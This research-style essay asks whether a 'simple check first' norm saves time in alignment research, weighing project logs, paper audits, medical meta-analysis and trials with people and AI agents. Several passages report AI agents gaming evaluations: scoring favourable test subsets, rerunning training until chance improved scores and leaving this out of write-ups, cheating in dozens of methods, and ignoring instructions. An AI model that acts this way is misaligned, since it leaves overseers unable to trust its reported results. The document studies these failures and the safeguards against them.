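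Saving time at one stage of work adds little to output if another stage sets the pace. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that gains in coding did not fully translate into output. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, where reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

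In research, the limiting stage may be coming up with good ideas. Steinhardt reports that ruling out ideas early saved considerable time, and that the usual constraint since then has been coming up with ideas rather than carrying them out. Another freed week is then worth less than the first one was. If a freed day is worth half an ordinary one, the saving in the example falls to 6.1 days in the first case and to about zero in the second. A team with a long list of promising projects would lose much less of the saving.

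### A published check may change nothing

Work on CCS continued after Emmons drew attention to the PCA comparison in May 2023. Later in 2023, Fry and colleagues proposed a loss function that gave almost the same probe as CCS at one setting and seemed somewhat more accurate at another. Bashkansky and colleagues used statements joined by "and" to work out which end of the CCS direction means "true", so the method would need no labels. In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem were still reworking the method, and their exact version extends to several variables at once.

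Someone counting the hours saved would have to decide which of this work the check should have prevented, and that depends on what each group was after. The 2023 work on joined statements addressed a problem that switching to PCA would have left in place, because PCA also finds a direction without showing which end is true. Schouten and Bloem wanted to understand an objective that people had only partly understood. It would be unfair to say that these researchers ignored the check.

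In the formula, a check that people don't act on takes time and saves none. If only one team in three stops after a bad result, the saving in the first case drops from 14.2 days to 3.4, and in the second the check takes 0.65 days more than it saves. The damage from wrong stops falls in proportion, since teams that ignore bad results carry on with good ideas as well as doomed ones.

A team that does act on a check also has to decide how much to drop. Farquhar and colleagues were less sure about the wider family of label-free consistency methods than about CCS, and put the chance that these wouldn't help directly with alignment at 70%. ICM, which belongs to that family, came two years later and did much better than CCS. It may still have no direct use for alignment, but a group that had rejected the whole family because of the CCS result would have had no reason to try it.

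## What data would settle the question

Most of the numbers in the formula for expected saving are guesses, but researchers could measure several of them. The easiest way would be for a team to log its own projects. Auditing published papers would take more effort, and running a randomised trial with human researchers would take still more. Researchers could run the trial with AI agents for far less money, but the result would be about agents, not people.

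| Design | Claim it tests | Main expense | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project log | Stopping, and matching within one team | A few minutes per project, for years | What the team would have done without the norm |
| Audit of published papers | Matching | Reproducing each paper's result | Projects that never became papers |
| Randomised trial with people | Productivity | About 8,600 person-days of research under trial rules | Wrong stops, unless the trial is enormous |
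| Randomised trial with agents | Productivity of agents | Computing, and people to check the results | Whether people would respond in the same way |

### A log of every project, including the dropped ones

A project log needs two short entries for every project, including those that ended in the first week because of a baseline result. At the start, the team records the idea and the simple check it plans, and forecasts what the check will show and how long the team would work on the idea before giving up if it turned out to be no good. At the end, the team records when it ran the check, what it decided and how many days it spent.

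Suppose a team forecasts that it would spend 40 days on a new loss function before giving up. It runs PCA on day two, sees no difference and stops. The estimated saving is 38 days. This is a guess about work that never happened, but the team made its forecast before seeing the result, so hindsight can't inflate it. The team can also check its forecasts against the failed projects that it did not stop early.

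The forecasts need protection from later editing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system in which each AI agent writes a short paper about its method before training, and the system freezes the text before any result exists. A time-stamped file would protect people's forecasts in the same way.

Written forecasts can be informative. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 12 collaborators to predict how AI agents had done on two research questions before showing them the results. Nine of the 11 who answered one survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame all but one of the technical obstacles they met. Without the survey, many of the collaborators might now remember having expected the agents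 to overcome them.

Software could collect much of the record automatically. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 4,465 work histories from 134 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each saved version of the code has a date, a score and labels for what the person changed. The leading competitors returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. In a log of alignment projects, an abandoned idea that did well after researchers returned to it would be the closest thing to direct evidence that they were wrong to drop it. Saved code doesn't capture all the work, though, and people presumably go back only to the ideas they still like.

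A laboratory could get a fairer estimate of wrong stops by reopening a random sample of dropped projects. In the earlier example with 200 projects, the check stops 61, of which 7 are good. If the laboratory reopened 20 of the 61 and gave each another month, it would find about two wrong stops on average. There is currently no estimate, and this would provide a rough one for about 400 person-days of work.

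A log would test the stopping claim directly, because each entry shows whether a bad result ended the project. It would also give the spread of project lengths, which anyone planning a trial needs. It can't test the productivity claim, because a team that adopts the norm and keeps a log can compare itself only with its own past, as Steinhardt did.

No fellowship, funder or laboratory appears to publish such a log of alignment projects done by people. The nearest thing comes from automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude agents at Anthropic on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents recorded their negative results and dead ends by default, and the researchers suggest that such records could save others from repeating the failures. A fellowship would be a good place to try keeping a log of people's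 projects, since it usually starts many at about the same time and already asks for proposals.

### An audit of published alignment papers

An audit could select alignment papers by a fixed rule and apply the method that Ellington and colleagues used on scientific journals. Only papers with a measurable outcome would qualify, such as those on detecting deception or training a model to resist jailbreaks. Auditors could start with the public benchmarks that Chen and colleagues assembled for ten such failures, including flattery, invented facts and leaks of private information.

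The audit would have to be larger than Ellington's to give a precise answer. Ellington's found 12 matches in 36 tasks, a rate of 33% with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With 100 papers and the same rate, the margin would be about 9 points.

Most of the work would go into reproducing the original results. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 20 scientific benchmarks for AI agents to improve on. Rerunning the published code was rarely enough. Three benchmarks needed a training pipeline missing from the original release, and two needed a new validation set. Two reviewers independently rechecked every task.

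Auditors who use agents also have to stop them from cheating. In a pilot on the original code and data, Zhong and colleagues found that agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results only on a favourable part of the test set. The team then hid the test data, used one separate agent to score the results and another to check for misconduct, and found no further cases. An audit would need the same precautions, because a baseline with access to the test answers could match a better method's score.

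Accuracy scores would test only the matching claim. To learn about stopping, the auditors could ask each paper's researchers when they first ran a baseline and how long they worked on the project afterwards. Their memories are unreliable, but the project's code history often shows when they first ran one.

### How medicine counts avoidable studies

Medical researchers can estimate how many studies were unnecessary by using a cumulative meta-analysis. This combines the results of several studies into one estimate, adding them one at a time in order of date and recalculating after each. Any study of the same question that started after the estimate stopped changing much may have been avoidable.

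The best-known example is aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues published a cumulative meta-analysis of 64 trials. An editorial in *The Lancet* argued from this that the twelfth trial, in 1992, had already settled the matter and that many later trials were unnecessary. By that count, up to 52 of the 64 trials (81%) were avoidable.

Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, accepts that this was probably true of blood loss but not of deaths. A large trial called BART ended early because patients on aprotinin were dying more often than patients on two alternative drugs. Their risk of death was about 53% higher, with a plausible range from 6% to 122%. The maker withdrew aprotinin from the market. A 2007 review had combined the deaths in 52 smaller studies and found no excess risk. Rosén found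 that one of these studies was not a randomised trial, only seven of the rest were designed to study deaths, and none was large enough to detect a difference.

David Henry, who led the 2007 review, replied that one reason to combine trials is to study outcomes that the individual trials did not target. His updated analysis still found no increase in deaths when it compared aprotinin with no treatment, while the extra risk appeared in comparisons with the alternative drugs. Henry also noted that two of the review's co-authors had helped plan and run BART, which owed a lot to the earlier meta-analyses. The reviews had therefore helped researchers decide what to study next as well as what to stop studying. *Intraoperative Hemostatic Agents in Thoracic Aortic Surgery*, a review, notes that scientists still dispute whether withdrawing aprotinin was right. *Aprotinin in high-risk isolated coronary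 artery bypass graft patients* reports no significant difference in deaths since the drug's return, but it studied only a small group of patients.

The method would transfer to alignment only where many studies have measured the same thing. The comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes comes closest, because several studies since late 2024 have scored both on similar tasks with the same family of open models. A reviewer could combine these results one at a time, in order of date, and find when a useful advantage for SAEs became implausible. Counting the later papers that tried to build better SAE probes would give the first estimate of avoidable work in alignment that does not rely on anyone's memory.

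That count would depend on the outcome, as it did with aprotinin. A later paper that used SAEs to find unfamiliar concepts would not be avoidable just because probes classify better. CCS is a harder case, because one of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents invented uses a CCS probe to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust. That method scored 0.93 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the weak model and 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels. The best result from people was 0.23, after two researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods. The probe was one of several components, so it is unclear how much it contributed. But a reviewer who had counted all further use of CCS as avoidable would have ruled out this project in advance.

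Drug companies have also built early checks into their organisation. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes Chorus, a small unit that operates independently within Eli Lilly. Chorus takes a drug from the choice of a candidate compound to clinical proof of concept, the point at which there is reasonable evidence that the drug works in patients. The company can then decide whether to pay for large trials. Comparing such a unit with the rest of its company wouldn't isolate the effect of early checks, because the unit has its own staff and methods and may receive compounds that suit quick testing.

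An alignment laboratory could fix this problem fairly easily by setting up a small group to run quick checks on other people's ideas. If the group received more proposals than it could handle, a lottery could decide which ones it checked, giving the laboratory a randomised comparison with little extra work. The people running the checks would also be less attached to the ideas than the people who proposed them.

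### A randomised trial with human researchers

In a larger trial, researchers would first write a proposal for each project. The organisers would then randomly assign half of the projects to a rule requiring a simple check in the first week, and the other half to ordinary practice. After a fixed period, they would count the days spent on every project, including those that ended early, and experts who did not know which projects had the rule would rate the results. Of the designs that use people, only this one tests the productivity claim.

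The number of projects needed in each half, or arm, of the trial is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the days spent on a project, a measure of how much projects vary, and δ is the saving the trial should detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. With a standard deviation of 30 days, the 14-day saving from the earlier example needs about 72 projects per arm. The 2-day saving needs about 3,500, because a saving one-seventh as large needs 49 times as many projects.

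Studies that recruit human researchers are much smaller. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each spent up to eight hours on the task. For a set of seven realistic research tasks, METR collected 71 attempts by 61 machine learning experts, each also lasting hours instead of months. The same formula gives the smallest saving that trials of these sizes could reliably detect:

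| Projects per arm | Comparable to | Smallest detectable saving |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Chen and colleagues' 28 researchers, one project each | 32 days |
| 35 | METR's 71 attempts | 20 days |
| 72 | Five groups of about 29 researchers | 14 days |
| 3,500 | No existing study of researchers | 2 days |

A single fellowship cohort could therefore detect the norm's effect only if the norm saved more than a month per project, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that it doesn't help. Several fellowships could pool their results over a few years, and 144 projects of 60 days each would take 8,640 person-days. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, that work would cost about $10 million, though most of it would be research that people were going to do anyway.

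A real trial would probably need more than 72 projects per arm. If 60% of researchers in the comparison arm ran the check without being told to, the measured saving would be only 40% of the true one, and the trial would need about 450 projects per arm. Organisers could assign whole teams instead of individual projects to stop colleagues copying one another, but projects in the same team tend to be similar. With five projects per team and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the trial would need about 130 projects per arm. If the standard deviation were 60 days instead of 30, all these project counts would quadruple.

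Wrong stops would be even harder to detect. In the earlier example, they reduce the share of all projects that are good and survive from 70% to 66.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 2,800 projects per arm. A trial with 72 per arm could therefore show that the norm saved two weeks per project and still miss a loss of good ideas that might outweigh the time saved.

Most fellowships last a fixed number of weeks, so a fellow who stops a bad project early spends the remaining time on something else and the total number of days does not change. The trial would therefore have to compare what the fellows produced, which is harder to measure than time and probably varies more between people.

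### The same trial with AI agents

With AI agents, unlike human teams, researchers can copy the whole workspace at the moment of decision and run the project both with and without a simple-first instruction.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) used this kind of set-up for a different question. In each round, several copies of an agent continued from the same workspace, and two of them received an extra directive. A copy with the directive won 81 of 178 rounds (46%), against the 50% expected if the directive made no difference. That gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 10 percentage points or more, so a trial of a simple-first instruction might need many more than 178 rounds.

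Running many agents is fairly inexpensive. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agent work, including computing, or about $22 an hour. At that rate, 144 runs of 50 hours each would cost about $160,000. The agents can also be simple. *FML-bench* (2026) compares strategies for research agents on 18 tasks and reports that the simplest, which keeps any change that improves the score, nearly matched the most complex.

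No trial from 2026 appears to have tested a simple-first instruction by itself. The closest one in alignment research is part of Chen and colleagues' study, which gave 30 runs a human researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. Agents in the first group had to implement the idea faithfully, compare it with the untrained model and then improve on it, but could abandon it after a fair try. Both groups reached similar scores. In Wen and colleagues' study, nine agents that were each given their own broad direction improved faster and ended with a higher score than nine agents without directions. Because similar instructions had different effects in these two closely related projects, a single trial of the simple-first instruction would not be enough.

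Wen and colleagues also saw agents try simple things first without being told to. In early development, they made the agents follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and full training, which worked less well than prescribing no sequence. Without one, the agents ran quick experiments that used few resources to test an idea's main assumption, and began full training only if it held. These observations come from development runs, not a controlled comparison. But if capable agents already do this, telling them to try the simple thing first would add little.

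Other instructions have had large effects. Zhong and colleagues gave agents extra guidance on coming up with ideas and managing experiments, along with regular checklists. The average improvement over the best published scientific models rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for OpenAI's Codex. The guidance led agents to try more varied ideas tied to the scientific problem, where they had previously settled into small adjustments. The simple-first norm might have a somewhat different effect, by keeping an agent close to the baseline. Because Zhong and colleagues added all the guidance at once, the effect of each part is unknown.

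A trial must also record whether the agents followed their instructions. Yan and colleagues compared 11 ordinary runs of Codex with 7 in which a short prompt described how expert people plan. Scores rose on some competitions, but of the six working habits they plotted, three moved toward the human pattern and three away from it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The agents acknowledged the rule at first and later ignored it.

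Researchers would also have to decide how to count an agent's effort. *PrimeScientist* (2026) counts research attempts, but only those that returned a valid score. Its agent, which decides how to allocate its effort, scored 0.774 on one benchmark with about half as many attempts as a standard agent, which scored 0.702. A trial of the simple-first norm would need to include failed attempts, since the norm is meant to prevent them.

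The wording of the instruction could distort the result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that were given the same data and question but different prior beliefs, and often reported opposite conclusions. An agent told that simple methods usually suffice might be quicker to call a result a tie. One remedy is to have a separate agent that hasn't been given that instruction read the results of the check. Results also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs on the same dataset frequently disagreed about whether a hypothesis had support. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that the workflow around an agent matters at least as much as the agent's abilities. When its agent gained access to the research literature, the share of its hypotheses that involved changing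 code rose from a few percent to about three-quarters.

### Agents that drop good ideas too soon

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The paper's method, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve on the baseline. If agents' elaborate ideas rarely beat a baseline, an instruction to try the simple thing first will look good because agents lose little by stopping there. It might look worse for researchers with better ideas.

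The agents' own reports would also be unreliable as trial data. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating among their 1,601 methods, and 26 of them involved the same trick. People would therefore have to check each run. If that took one working day per run at $150 an hour, checking 144 runs would cost about $173,000, more than the runs themselves.

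Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped ideas too early, the opposite problem to the researchers who kept working on CCS and SAEs. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents began with reasonable and ambitious ideas, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent considered six approaches to detecting when a model's data has changed and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It concluded that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote one of the original papers, called "a huge leap".

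These quick checks came first, as the norm recommends, and the agents believed them too readily. A trial might therefore find that a simple-first instruction harms agents, although the same rule could help people who tend to hold on to ideas for too long. The evidence comes from five runs on two questions, and newer models may have better judgement. One of those runs used GPT-5.6 Sol and failed in much the same way. But Epoch's test includes a similar case with a newer model. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, although the method was known to work and the model's training data probably included the SDPO paper.

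A trial could create such cases on purpose. Researchers would give agents a mix of ideas they knew would work and ideas they knew would fail, and count how many of the good ones the agents dropped with and without the simple-first instruction. This would measure the rate of wrong stops. Logs would allow only an estimate of that rate, and only if researchers reopened projects, while a trial with people would need thousands of projects to detect it. The good ideas would have to come from unpublished work, as Kirgis and colleagues' questions did. Otherwise an agent might recognise the answer, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did when it based its method on SDPO without mentioning it.
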